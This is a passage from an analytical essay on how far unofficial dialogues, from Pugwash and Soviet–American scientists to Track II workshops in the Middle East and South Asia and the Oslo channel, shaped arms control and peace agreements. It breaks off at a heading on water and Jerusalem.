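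Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow. In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to agree to limits on missile defence. Kosygin refused and, as McNamara later recalled, replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. More than three years after the Udaipur conference, the scientists had either not reached Kosygin or not persuaded him.

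The Soviet position changed over the following year. In September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system of its own, Sentinel. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and Soviet leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December. In June 1968, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles.

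The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the official talks until November 1969. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The United States withdrew in 2002.

### Evangelista's evidence and the rival explanations

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence. He used Russian archives and interviews with scientists and policymakers on both sides, and concluded that transnational actors "at times played a crucial role" in Soviet policy.

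His evidence is strongest on access to Soviet leaders. Brezhnev, Kosygin and a few others made the main decisions on arms control, and Soviet members of Pugwash had personal or institutional ties to several of them. Kosygin's daughter, Liudmila Gvishiani, a specialist on the United States, went to several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. One regular Soviet participant was a KGB officer who could have reported directly to the leadership. Soviet leaders therefore had many chances to hear the argument.

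There is less evidence that they accepted it. In the years before the treaty, Soviet officials began to justify limits in terms of strategic stability, in public and in private talks with Americans. They may have believed what they said, or they may have borrowed the Americans' language because it made a deal easier. Evangelista found very little record of scientists putting the case directly to Soviet leaders. He told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

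He did find a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972. It credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty, the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaties on the seabed and biological weapons. That is nearly every major arms control agreement of the period. Evangelista and colleagues point out that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so he had reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Spencer mentions in *The impact of Pugwash* that Rotblat also believed Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had shaped Soviet policy on missile defence, but Rotblat was hardly neutral either.

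The main rival explanation is that missile defence was expensive and didn't work. Soviet projects had gone badly, internal assessments were pessimistic, and the Moscow system ended up much smaller than planned. If the leaders had already lost faith in the technology, a treaty would have secured the agreement with Washington that they wanted while requiring them to give up little. They wouldn't have needed to understand strategic stability. Evangelista replies that optimism about missile defence in Moscow was still too strong for technical doubts to explain the decision. If he is right, the scientists' argument probably mattered a great deal, but the surviving evidence doesn't settle the question.

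The American programme explains the timing better than the scientists' influence does. At Glassboro, Johnson was asking Kosygin to give up a system that the Soviet Union was building and the United States was not. A year later, the Americans had a programme too, and Gromyko made his announcement three days after the US Senate voted to keep funding it. Soviet leaders didn't need a theory of stability to want to stop a technically stronger rival from building such a system. The American programme explains less well why Soviet diplomats proposed tight limits during the negotiations, because fear of the American system could have led them to seek a looser deal that left room for a bigger Soviet one.

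Soviet leaders would also have heard the argument without Pugwash. McNamara put it to Kosygin in person, and American negotiators repeated it during the official talks. At most, the scientists could have presented it earlier and been more trusted than American officials.

The treaty also does not show that the American government had accepted the scientists' reasoning. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration's aims in the negotiations combined disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union.

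The timing fits the claim, because Millionshchikov changed his mind well before his government did, but nobody has found the direct evidence that process tracing calls a "smoking gun". The dialogue almost certainly changed the views of some senior Soviet scientists, who probably made their leaders more familiar with the case for limits. The chance that those leaders would have signed a similar treaty anyway is close to even.

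### What later historians have added

Historians have learned much more about Pugwash since 1999, but mostly about how it worked. Kraft, Sachse and their contributors used archives in several countries, including Russia, China and Czechoslovakia. They confirm that Soviet members had access to power and that the state supervised them closely. One contributor, Fabian Lüscher, shows that Soviet members had to repeat enough of the official line to keep the Communist Party's support while persuading Western colleagues that they could think for themselves.

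This supports the early steps of Evangelista's account. It also complicates his evidence, because a Soviet scientist who praised arms limits at a conference might have been persuaded or might have been following instructions.

The new research does not test whether the scientists' advice changed leaders' decisions. Most of the chapters cover 1955 to 1965, before Soviet policy on missile defence changed. Kraft and Sachse, the editors, call influence a "thorny question". Pugwash leaders preferred to do sensitive business in person or by telephone, and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. The editors therefore propose moving away from a narrow concern with influence and studying what Pugwash meant to its members and how it brought scientists into politics.

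That is a reasonable choice for historians of science, but it takes the policy question no further than Evangelista did. In his commentary on their volume, he remarks that many of the chapters contain curiously little about the organisation's effect on war and peace. Lodovica Clavarino made a similar point about an earlier collection, though she thought that avoiding the subject had perhaps been wise. Kubbig (1998) had already found that Pugwash was an important forum for communication but had clear limits.

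Later work also shows that Western participants were less independent than they suggested. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred members of an official advisory board on arms control from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. In 1964, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the usual presidential greeting to a Pugwash conference. The physicist Bernard Feld admitted he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual at the next conference because he felt Washington was testing the group.

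### The 1986 seismic monitoring project

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to develop defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who held Millionshchikov's old post at the Academy, set up a Committee of Soviet Scientists. In a reversal of the roles of the 1960s, he hoped American scientists would help persuade their own government that missile defence was a mistake.

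Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked closely with Velikhov, judged that the committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate. He thought it had more effect in Moscow, where it helped persuade the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to rely on countermeasures rather than compete with SDI. Gorbachev may not have needed much persuading, since countermeasures were far cheaper than a matching system.

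The same group then took up nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere except underground. American weapons laboratories argued that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet government would not accept the monitoring and inspections that the United States wanted on Soviet territory. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined.

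That September, at a meeting in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might be allowed to set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was working on a similar idea. In early 1986 he wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev for permission, but he learned that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept his proposal and was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised him to try the Academy instead, and an Academy delegation responded warmly in March.

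In April, von Hippel joined a group of parliamentarians visiting Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements over tea, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He then took the group to see Velikhov, who began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of that meeting, von Hippel and Velikhov had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

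Three groups brought proposals to the workshop. Two of the plans needed the Reagan administration's cooperation, which they could not get, while the NRDC could commit at once. It agreed with the Academy to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

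The Soviet moratorium lasted until February 1987, so for the first months the team had no Soviet explosions to record. It could measure earthquakes and background noise, which engineers would need data on to design a permanent network. The main result was political, in that Soviet officials had let foreigners put instruments beside one of the country's most secret places.

Official verification soon went much further. The December 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections on each side's territory. In 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A 1990 protocol to an older treaty limiting the size of underground tests allowed on-site measurements and the use of seismic stations in the other country.

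Von Hippel thought the project had probably had more political impact than Gorbachev's moratorium, because it demonstrated Soviet willingness to accept monitoring before the 1987 treaty. But he was a participant, and the project did not create that willingness, since Gorbachev had publicly offered on-site inspection of a test ban in January 1986, before the Academy agreed to anything. Soviet diplomats also accepted inspections of military exercises in September 1986, in an agreement that 35 states had been negotiating since 1984. For the 1988 explosions, the American government was mainly interested in a different technique, which used a cable in a hole near the bomb.

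The evidence for a smaller claim is very good. Without the project, no American instruments would have been near the Soviet test site in the summer of 1986, because the Reagan administration opposed a test ban and the Soviet foreign ministry had turned the NRDC down. Two years before the governments measured each other's explosions, the project made Gorbachev's offer more believable by showing that the Soviet government would act on it.

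### Why one adviser can be enough

In both cases, the Soviet scientists already had their leaders' trust before they took up the issue, and they had met the same Americans repeatedly. Their leaders also had their own reasons to want an agreement. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted a success in arms control, and Gorbachev wanted a test ban that Washington kept refusing. The scientists gave the leaders arguments and practical help for policies they already leaned towards. There is no sign in either case that an adviser talked a hostile leader into something new, and Glassboro suggests that would have been hard.

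Evangelista calls the Soviet pattern the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised state, a few people decide policy, so an adviser who persuades them has no legislature or press campaign to overcome. Velikhov's relationship with Gorbachev let the NRDC bypass a ministry that had said no. In the United States, scientists could criticise the government openly but found it harder to reach anyone who could change its policy.

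The same concentration of power makes this route to influence fragile. The state that sends a trusted scientist abroad can keep him at home the next year, and an adviser who depends on one leader loses his influence when that leader falls. China's government, which also chose and briefed its delegates, stopped sending them to Pugwash in the early 1960s and did not resume until 1985. During those years the physicist Zhou Peiyuan still kept in touch with foreign colleagues and acted as an intermediary for some initiatives, as Gordon Barrett describes in Kraft and Sachse's volume. American opponents of nuclear testing had a slower route through Congress, which did not impose a moratorium until 1992, but no president could have closed that route by dismissing an adviser.

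## Regional arms-control workshops in the Middle East and South Asia

Few of the people who attended arms-control workshops in the Middle East and South Asia in the 1990s could take an idea straight to their country's leader, as Velikhov could with Gorbachev. The organisers, most of them Western, hoped instead to teach arms control to so many officers, diplomats and academics that governments would eventually hear the ideas from their own people.

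The political scientist Dalia Dassa Kaye wrote the best-known study of whether this worked. She set out her account in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005) and developed it in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND Corporation monograph. She concluded that the workshops changed what many participants knew and thought but rarely changed policy, and that they made somewhat more progress in South Asia than in the Middle East.

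Kaye compared these regions because both had nuclear weapons, a dominant territorial dispute, and security dialogues started by outsiders in the early 1990s. Much of her evidence on the Middle East came from anonymous interviews in 2005 with participants in Cairo, Amman, Jerusalem and Tel Aviv. For South Asia she relied mostly on other scholars' published accounts. Her cases include dialogues that achieved little, but many of her sources were participants, who seldom saw what ministries did with the results. Kaye calls all the meetings "track two", although some were Track 1.5.

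### Socialisation, filtering and transmission

Kaye starts from the premise that people can dislike an enemy and still decide that cooperation would serve their interests. She points out that the French began working with Germany after the Second World War decades before they felt friendlier toward Germans. By this standard, a workshop succeeds if an Israeli general leaves still distrusting Egypt but convinced that advance notice of naval exercises is worth having.

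Kaye divides the path from workshop to policy into three stages. The first, socialisation, is mostly teaching. Outside experts bring concepts and examples, largely from the Cold War, and the organisers choose a small group of people with government contacts. If it goes well, the participants learn how arms control works and what the other side fears. An Israeli academic told Kaye that the Iranians he met seemed genuinely to fear an Israeli attack. Contact can also make things worse. Another Israeli came away from a meeting with a Syrian newly convinced that the gap between their countries was unbridgeable.

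Participants then have to adapt the imported concepts to local concerns and win support for them among people who did not attend, a process Kaye calls filtering. For example, a retired Pakistani general might argue in a newspaper that notice of missile tests protects Pakistan from an accidental war, without presenting it as something that once worked for Americans and Russians. Successful filtering produces local research institutes, joint papers and a public debate in which a politician can safely favour the idea. Kaye found that dialogues often stalled at this stage. Many participants did not spread the ideas at home, where people could accuse them of helping the enemy or promoting a Western scheme.

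In the last stage, transmission, ideas with some domestic support become policy. This requires what Kaye calls a mentor, an official with the power to act who finds the idea politically useful. It also requires a fairly calm region, because few ministers will propose cooperation with a neighbour soon after a bombing. Kaye counts only major changes as transmission, such as a new military doctrine, a lower defence budget or an arms-control regime, and in 2005 she judged that neither region had achieved one. An agreement to give notice of missile tests would not meet her standard, but it still counts as uptake, and most of the evidence concerns steps of about this size.

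In 2005 Kaye described the stages as largely sequential, but in the 2007 RAND monograph she wrote that they need not come in order, which fits her examples better. In several of the clearest cases of influence in both regions, ideas passed from participants to officials with little public debate. Filtering may be necessary for a large change in security policy, but governments seem able to adopt small measures without it.

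### The Middle East workshops and the official talks

The Middle East workshops developed alongside an official negotiation. After the Madrid peace conference of 1991, Israel and many Arab states joined a working group on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS), which the United States and Russia chaired. Syria stayed away, and Iran and Iraq were not members. The delegates worked on modest measures, such as procedures for preventing incidents at sea, and planned a regional security centre in Amman. Egypt wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear weapons, but Israel wanted to postpone that discussion until the region was at peace. The talks broke down over this dispute in 1995, before the centre began work.

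Unofficial groups discussed many of the same subjects. Arabs and Israelis met to consider notice of troop movements, verification, and cooperation in rescuing ships. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research produced an arms-control handbook and ran courses on verification technology. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) worked with experts from the region on a plan for a regional security regime, which Peter Jones wrote up in 1998. The RAND monograph estimates that organisers held about 100 events in the 1990s, with some 750 participants, about 200 of them from the military.

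Those figures show that the workshops reached many people. As evidence that the teaching had an effect, the monograph mentions senior Iranian advisers and Egyptian officials who used the language of cooperative security, the idea that rivals can become safer by accepting shared limits and exchanging information. This evidence has the same weakness as Soviet officials' talk of strategic stability, because officials can use the vocabulary without holding the belief. Arab and Israeli officials were also learning about arms control in the ACRS talks, so some of the credit belongs to Track I.

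The most substantial claim is that Track II work influenced the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. A Jordanian who had written a study with an Israeli in a Track II group told Kaye that the study affected how senior Jordanian officials, including the king, thought about the Israeli side, and ultimately influenced the treaty's section on security. In the monograph's summary, Kaye writes without qualification that Track II concepts influenced parts of the treaty.

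The treaty does contain ideas that the workshops promoted. It commits both countries to creating a Conference on Security and Cooperation in the Middle East, modelled on the European conference that brought the Cold War blocs together. But diplomats already knew that model well, and officials from both countries had been discussing regional security in ACRS since 1992. The wording therefore doesn't show where the negotiators got the idea, and a co-author may overstate the influence of their own study.

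Kaye's evidence on personal contacts is more convincing because the claims are smaller and more specific. American analysts told her that an Israeli participant with links to the Likud party had used his Jordanian contacts to arrange for Benjamin Netanyahu, before he became prime minister, to meet Jordanian officials, including Crown Prince Hassan. An Israeli participant said that political leaders had used contacts from these groups to pass messages and clarify points. Neither example involves a new policy, but in both cases leaders got information they might otherwise have obtained later or not at all.

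One attempt at a locally led dialogue shows how filtering can fail. Egyptian, Israeli and Jordanian strategists met to discuss nuclear weapons, in a project sponsored by Egypt and run through an Egyptian-born professor at DePaul University in Chicago. Israeli officials suspected that Egypt was using the group to turn Israeli academics against their own government's nuclear policy. According to an account that Kaye cites, the Israeli government tried to persuade the United States to stop funding the project. The project had the regional ownership that Kaye recommends, but it did not look neutral because one of its owners was a party to the dispute.

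After 1995 the unofficial meetings were almost the only place where Arabs and Israelis could discuss regional arms control. The meetings probably preserved some expertise, but there were no official negotiations in which to use it. An Egyptian participant in the SIPRI project told Kaye that a future security structure would depend largely on such work, once Israel and its neighbours had made peace. Israel and its neighbours never made the general peace he had in mind, and the plan remains unused.

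### Risk reduction centres, monitoring and the sea

In South Asia, the US government sponsored an India–Pakistan dialogue named after Neemrana, the Indian fort where it first met. The dialogue was modelled on the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between prominent Americans and Soviets that began in 1960, and was intended partly to design and popularise limits on nuclear weapons. Neemrana participants also wrote a paper on options for Kashmir, which both countries claim, and presented it to both governments. The Delhi Policy Group regularly briefed the two foreign ministries on its own nuclear discussions. These dialogues got their work to officials, which many others fail to do.

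Workshop participants also discussed nuclear risk reduction centres, like those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. These permanently staffed offices exchange notices about missile launches and other events that the other side might misread. Similar centres would have given India and Pakistan a routine way to explain an alarming event before anyone reacted to it. The RAND monograph reports that ideas from workshops on reducing nuclear risks had surfaced in the official dialogue. The two governments agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries, the senior civil servants in each foreign ministry, but they have not created the centres. Officials can choose whether to use a hotline, whereas sending notices would have been the job of a centre's staff.

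The Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, hosted visitors from India and Pakistan, many of them retired officers. They studied how sensors, cameras and satellite images could verify an agreement. This mattered for disputes such as the one over the Siachen Glacier in Kashmir, where each army fears that if it withdraws, the other will take its positions. Remote sensors could warn of such a move, but they could not settle a separate disagreement over whether Pakistan should first record where the troops stood, and both armies are still there.

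Maritime cooperation was an easier subject, since navies already have shared rules of conduct and neither side had to discuss Kashmir. Retired naval officers from the region met in a Canadian project based at Dalhousie University. In 2003, two retired admirals, one Indian and one Pakistani, wrote a joint paper at Sandia on confidence-building measures at sea. In October 2005 the governments agreed to set up a communication link between India's coast guard and Pakistan's maritime security agency. The timing is consistent with these dialogues having influenced the agreement. However, each country regularly arrested the other's fishermen for crossing a disputed boundary, so officials had an obvious reason to want such a link anyway. The governments have not concluded the broader agreement on preventing incidents at sea that they promised in 1999.

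The strongest South Asian example of influence in Kaye's 2005 paper is the December 1996 treaty between India and Bangladesh, which settled a long dispute over sharing the Ganges at the Farakka Barrage, a dam just inside India. Two participants in an unofficial dialogue between the countries, I. K. Gujral of India and S. A. M. S. Kibria of Bangladesh, had become foreign minister and finance minister earlier that year. But both had come to power with new governments that wanted better relations and might have settled the dispute anyway. Navnita Chadha Behera, the scholar Kaye cites on the case, called such direct influence rare in South Asia.

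### From the workshops to the missile-test agreement

The RAND monograph lists the 2005 India–Pakistan agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests among the measures that Track II groups discussed first and governments later carried out. A government that detects a missile launch by a hostile neighbour has a few minutes to decide whether it is a test or an attack, and advance notice makes a test much less likely to cause alarm.

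The idea of giving notice of missile launches was older than the workshops. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. In 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of large military exercises. Unofficial groups discussed extending this practice to missiles during the 1990s. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

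The first official commitment came nine months after those tests. In a memorandum signed at Lahore on 21 February 1999, each government agreed to notify the other of ballistic missile tests and to conclude a formal agreement on doing so. Both gave notice of tests that April, more than six years before the formal agreement. The main question for attribution is therefore what led officials to make the Lahore commitment.

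A war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and a military standoff in 2001–2002 halted progress, but unofficial work continued. In May 2003 the Stimson Center, an American research institute, held a workshop in England on controlling escalation, where Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, spoke about missiles. In a later paper, Khan thanks several participants and advisers, including two former army chiefs, General V. P. Malik of India and General Jehangir Karamat of Pakistan. The workshop could not have produced a commitment made four years earlier, but it may have helped influential people think through the details. Khan had worked on arms control for the Pakistani military, so he could also tell the workshop how officials were already thinking.

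Official talks resumed in 2004 after the leaders of India and Pakistan met and opened a new peace process. Pakistan proposed a draft missile-test agreement at talks in Islamabad that year, and India asked for more time to consider it, according to The Daily Star's *India, Pakistan likely to clinch missile test deal* (2005). Officials agreed on a text in New Delhi on 5–6 August 2005, India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament. The agreement would bring "predictability and transparency of intent", according to a joint statement quoted in Dawn's *Accord on Nuke Hotline, Missile Tests With India*. The two foreign secretaries signed it in Islamabad on 3 October, according to the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005).

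Each country must give at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day period in which it plans to test. The agreement also keeps launch sites at least 40 kilometres, and planned impact areas at least 75 kilometres, from the border and from the line that divides Kashmir. The preamble, reproduced in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), refers to the Lahore memorandum but not to any unofficial work. Treaties normally omit such work, so the omission is weak evidence about who influenced the agreement. An earlier workshop paper with the same distances would be strong evidence of transfer, because the 1988 agreement had no such rule.

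The general match between the workshops' agenda and the agreement is much weaker evidence. The workshops covered so many Cold War measures that almost anything the governments adopted would have matched something. If the workshops had discussed 18 of 20 well-known measures, officials who had never heard of the workshops and chose one of the 20 at random would still have picked a match 90 percent of the time. Even if influence from the workshops guaranteed a match, finding one would multiply the odds of influence by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

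The agreement's omissions also suggest that officials were following their own priorities. It does not cover cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can manoeuvre. Arms Control Today reported that Pakistan tested its first cruise missile on 11 August 2005, five days after officials settled the text. The agreement also omits surface-to-air missiles, and India tested two on the day of the signing. A Pakistani official told the magazine that the scope reflected reservations on both sides.

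Track II probably made the idea more familiar to the two governments' advisers, which may have made drafting easier. But the governments had a public model to copy and strong reasons to act after the 1998 tests, and the 2004 peace process explains the timing of the final text well. They would very probably have signed a similar agreement at about the same time without the workshops.

### Why South Asia went further

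Kaye found more filtering and more official use of Track II ideas in South Asia than in the Middle East. She explains this mostly by differences between the two regions' societies and institutions.

| Condition | Middle East | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between the main rivals | Many governments did not recognise Israel | India and Pakistan had diplomatic relations |
| Support for reconciliation | Governments ahead of the public | Public ahead of governments |
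| Public debate on nuclear weapons | No comparable activism | More open after the 1998 tests |
| Regional organisation that included the main rivals | None after ACRS | South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation |
| Local centres for regional security | Very few | Several, founded in the 1990s |

The RAND monograph adds that South Asians shared more culture and had a stronger democratic tradition. All of these explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two regions with this many differences can't show which differences mattered. The monograph also appeared during an unusually good period in India–Pakistan relations, when the governments were looking for measures to adopt, whereas the official Middle Eastern talks had stopped more than a decade earlier.

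In November 2008, gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India suspended the peace process. The cultural ties and research institutes remained, although the regional organisation has not held a summit since 2014. Yet India and Pakistan have not signed a major new nuclear agreement since February 2007, when they agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. This suggests that the political opening of 2004 did more to produce official agreements than the slower-changing social differences did.

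Two of the monograph's other examples look weaker now. It reported that an unofficial group's proposal for a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India had moved into official talks. India later withdrew from those talks, and nobody has built the pipeline to India. The monograph also mentioned a Pakistani general with long experience of Track II who had become ambassador to the United States. The general, Mahmud Ali Durrani, then became Pakistan's national security adviser, the kind of high office that proponents of socialisation hope participants will reach. The prime minister dismissed him within a year, in January 2009, after he publicly confirmed that the surviving Mumbai gunman was Pakistani.

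### Narrow groups, domestic hostility and the regional climate

Kaye found the autonomy dilemma in both regions, and added that the more independent participants did not necessarily represent opinion at home. She advised including some people hostile to the process, because they might later hold important posts. Including them makes the meetings harder to run, and some of them will leave with their views confirmed.

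Proposals often met stronger opposition at home than among the workshop participants. The intelligence services of India and Pakistan disliked measures that would reveal more about their countries' military budgets and doctrines. Because Western governments and foundations paid for so many dialogues, opponents could also describe the ideas as foreign interference. In the Middle East, an unpopular government that adopted a proposal associated with Israel or the United States would have given its opponents another reason to attack it.

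When official peace talks were going well, more people were willing to attend workshops and to discuss afterwards what they had heard. Private contact with the other side would have been most valuable during a crisis, but that was also when it was riskiest for participants. Workshops can develop ideas and contacts in better periods, but organisers have little control over how long those periods last.

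### The Ottawa Dialogue and the 2025 crisis

Jones later founded the Ottawa Dialogue at the University of Ottawa, which has brought together Indians and Pakistanis since 2009 to discuss nuclear weapons and other security problems. Its participants have included retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials, so it largely avoids the problem of participants who lack government contacts. But it began just after the official peace process collapsed. India and Pakistan have made no major new nuclear agreements since then, which is consistent with Jones's view that Track II ideas have the most influence during rare political openings. The lack of agreements doesn't show that the dialogue had no effect, because retired officials may have given useful private advice that didn't lead to one.

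Even senior participants can be punished for this kind of contact. Asad Durrani, who had led Pakistan's main intelligence agency, and A. S. Dulat, who had led India's, got to know each other through Track II meetings and published a book of their conversations in 2018. The Pakistani army opened an inquiry into Durrani and the government barred him from leaving the country, which gave other retired officers good reason to be wary of similar contact.

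The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 severely tested the channels between them. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days. The 2005 agreement had almost no bearing on the fighting because it covers planned ballistic missile tests, not weapons fired in combat.

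The official hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations did matter. It dates from after the 1971 war, well before the workshops. India's director general said his Pakistani counterpart brusquely refused to talk when he tried to explain the first strikes. On the afternoon of 10 May, the Pakistani director general called him, and they agreed to stop firing that day. American officials had also been speaking to both governments. Pakistan credited the United States with helping to bring about the ceasefire, while India insisted the two armies had arranged it directly.

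The main public accounts of the ceasefire describe no role for unofficial dialogue. This does not rule one out, because a retired general who phoned an old workshop acquaintance that week would have had good reason to keep the call private.

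## Draft agreements and participants who became negotiators: the Israeli–Palestinian talks

The regional workshops of the 1990s tried to influence governments by teaching arms control to large numbers of officers and academics. An unofficial group can influence governments more directly when negotiators bargain over a text it has written, or when a government appoints one of its members to the negotiating team. Both methods leave records that can be checked, either a dated draft or a list of delegates.

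Israeli–Palestinian talks have produced both draft agreements and participants who became negotiators. The 1993 Oslo agreement grew from a draft that two Israeli academics wrote with officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Ten years later, prominent people from both sides wrote a much more complete agreement, but no government adopted it.

### How Oslo became official

In 1992 Israel was negotiating in Washington with Palestinians who did not belong to the PLO, because it refused to deal with the PLO directly. The talks were making no progress. Terje Rød-Larsen, a Norwegian sociologist who ran a research institute, offered to host a separate channel. He made the offer to Yossi Beilin, a Labour politician who became Israel's deputy foreign minister that summer. Ahmed Qurei, known as Abu Ala, the head of the PLO's economics department, had raised the idea of Norwegian involvement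 with Rød-Larsen in February, according to Waage's *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*.

Beilin worked through two academics without government posts, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak. They first met Abu Ala and two aides near Oslo on 20 January 1993, the day after Israel's parliament repealed the law against meeting PLO members. Accounts differ on how much Beilin's superiors knew. According to My Jewish Learning's *Oslo Negotiations*, Foreign Minister Shimon Peres heard the proposal beforehand and did not veto it, but told Beilin to avoid official involvement. In other accounts, Peres learned of the talks only after they had begun, and then informed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin.

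Oslo began as Track II for the Israelis, but for the Palestinians it was close to an official negotiation from the first day. Hirschfeld and Pundak could promise nothing and Israel could disown them, so Israel could explore the PLO's views without committing itself. Abu Ala, however, worked for the PLO, and Waage points out that the channel gave the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, direct control of the Palestinian side.

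By March 1993 the group had a draft declaration of principles. Abu Ala wanted proof that the Israeli government stood behind it and asked it to send an official. Peres offered to go himself, but Rabin thought that would commit the government too far, so they agreed to send Uri Savir, the director general of the foreign ministry. Oslo stopped being Track II when Savir joined the talks in May. Joel Singer, a former military lawyer, followed in June and rewrote much of the draft.

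The Los Angeles Times (1993) counted 18 secret meetings over eight months before the negotiators initialled the agreement in Oslo in August. The two sides signed it at the White House on 13 September. It provided for up to five years of Palestinian self-government, starting in Gaza and Jericho, and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later talks. Israel and the PLO also recognised each other in an exchange of letters. Israel then withdrew from parts of the territories and a Palestinian Authority took office, but the later talks never produced a final settlement.

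### What the academics changed

Fischer (2022), introducing a collection of documents at the Israel State Archives, reports that the government's files there contain no record of the talks, even for the months when officials took part. The Archives have a first-hand record only because Hirschfeld gave them his papers.

Those papers are good evidence that a text moved from the academics to the officials. Israel State Archives' *The Road to Oslo, List of Documents, Files and Bibliography* includes a report that Singer sent to Rabin and Peres on 15 June 1993, two days after he met Abu Ala. The report describes the main points of the "agreed statement of principles" and what still needed clarification. So within a month of Savir's arrival, Israeli officials were working from an existing text. The academics also stayed involved, and Hirschfeld and Pundak were still sending reports to Peres, Beilin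 and Savir on 13 July.

It is harder to say whether Israel and the PLO would have reached an agreement without these talks. Norad, Norway's development agency, holds that leaders on both sides already wanted a settlement because of global and regional changes. The PLO had lost its Soviet backing, and much of its Arab funding after it sided with Iraq in the Gulf War. Rabin had won an election promising a quick deal on Palestinian self-government. He also had other ways to reach Arafat. That summer he used a cabinet minister and an Arab Israeli doctor who knew Arafat to check what the PLO would accept.

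Some agreement between Israel and the PLO was therefore likely within a few years. Without the academics, it almost certainly would not have come by August 1993, because the Washington talks had been stuck for well over a year and there is no sign that anyone else had a draft that the PLO leadership had helped to write. Of the dialogues discussed so far, Oslo has the best evidence that it affected the text and timing of an agreement.

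### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, the social psychologist who took John Burton's workshop method to the United States, believed that his meetings had helped make Oslo possible. Nicholasen's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman* reports that he ran a pilot workshop with a Harvard class in 1971 and had held more than seventy sessions by 2013. The participants included members of parliament, party activists, journalists and former officials. For years most workshops were single events, but in 1990 Kelman and Nadim Rouhana began a series in which the same Israelis and Palestinians met repeatedly.

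Kelman claimed that the workshops contributed to Oslo by training people who could negotiate productively, supplying information and ideas that the negotiators used, and helping to create a political atmosphere in which both sides were open to a new relationship. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for any of these contributions. His judgement deserves weight because he had co-organised the later workshops and would have shared the credit.

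The claim that participants moved into official roles is the easiest to check. By Kelman's account, four of the six original Palestinian members of the continuing workshop joined the Palestinian negotiating teams in 1991, and some of the Israelis later became ambassadors or ministers. That is transfer through people, but the 1991 teams went to the official talks that ended up in Washington, and Oslo succeeded by bypassing those talks. At Oslo, Hirschfeld and Pundak owed their places to Beilin, and Abu Ala owed his to Arafat.

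The claim about ideas is weaker because the main ideas were already public. Israel and Egypt had agreed on a five-year period of Palestinian self-government in the Camp David Accords of 1978, where any negotiator could have found it. What participants learned about the other side may also have faded. At each meeting of the continuing workshop, Rouhana saw signs of what he called "unlearning", in which people could not always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations outside the workshop were bad.

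No one can test the claim about atmosphere directly. By 1993, European institutions and others had organised hundreds of Israeli–Palestinian meetings. Rouhana thinks that together these may have built support that the Israeli government could draw on once it decided to talk to the PLO. He finds no evidence that the meetings prompted that decision, and gives more weight to the continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the PLO's weakness and the end of the Cold War. Kelman's workshops probably made contact with the PLO more acceptable to some influential Israelis, but they were a small share of the meetings, and their effect on Oslo was probably slight.

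### Water and Jerusalem

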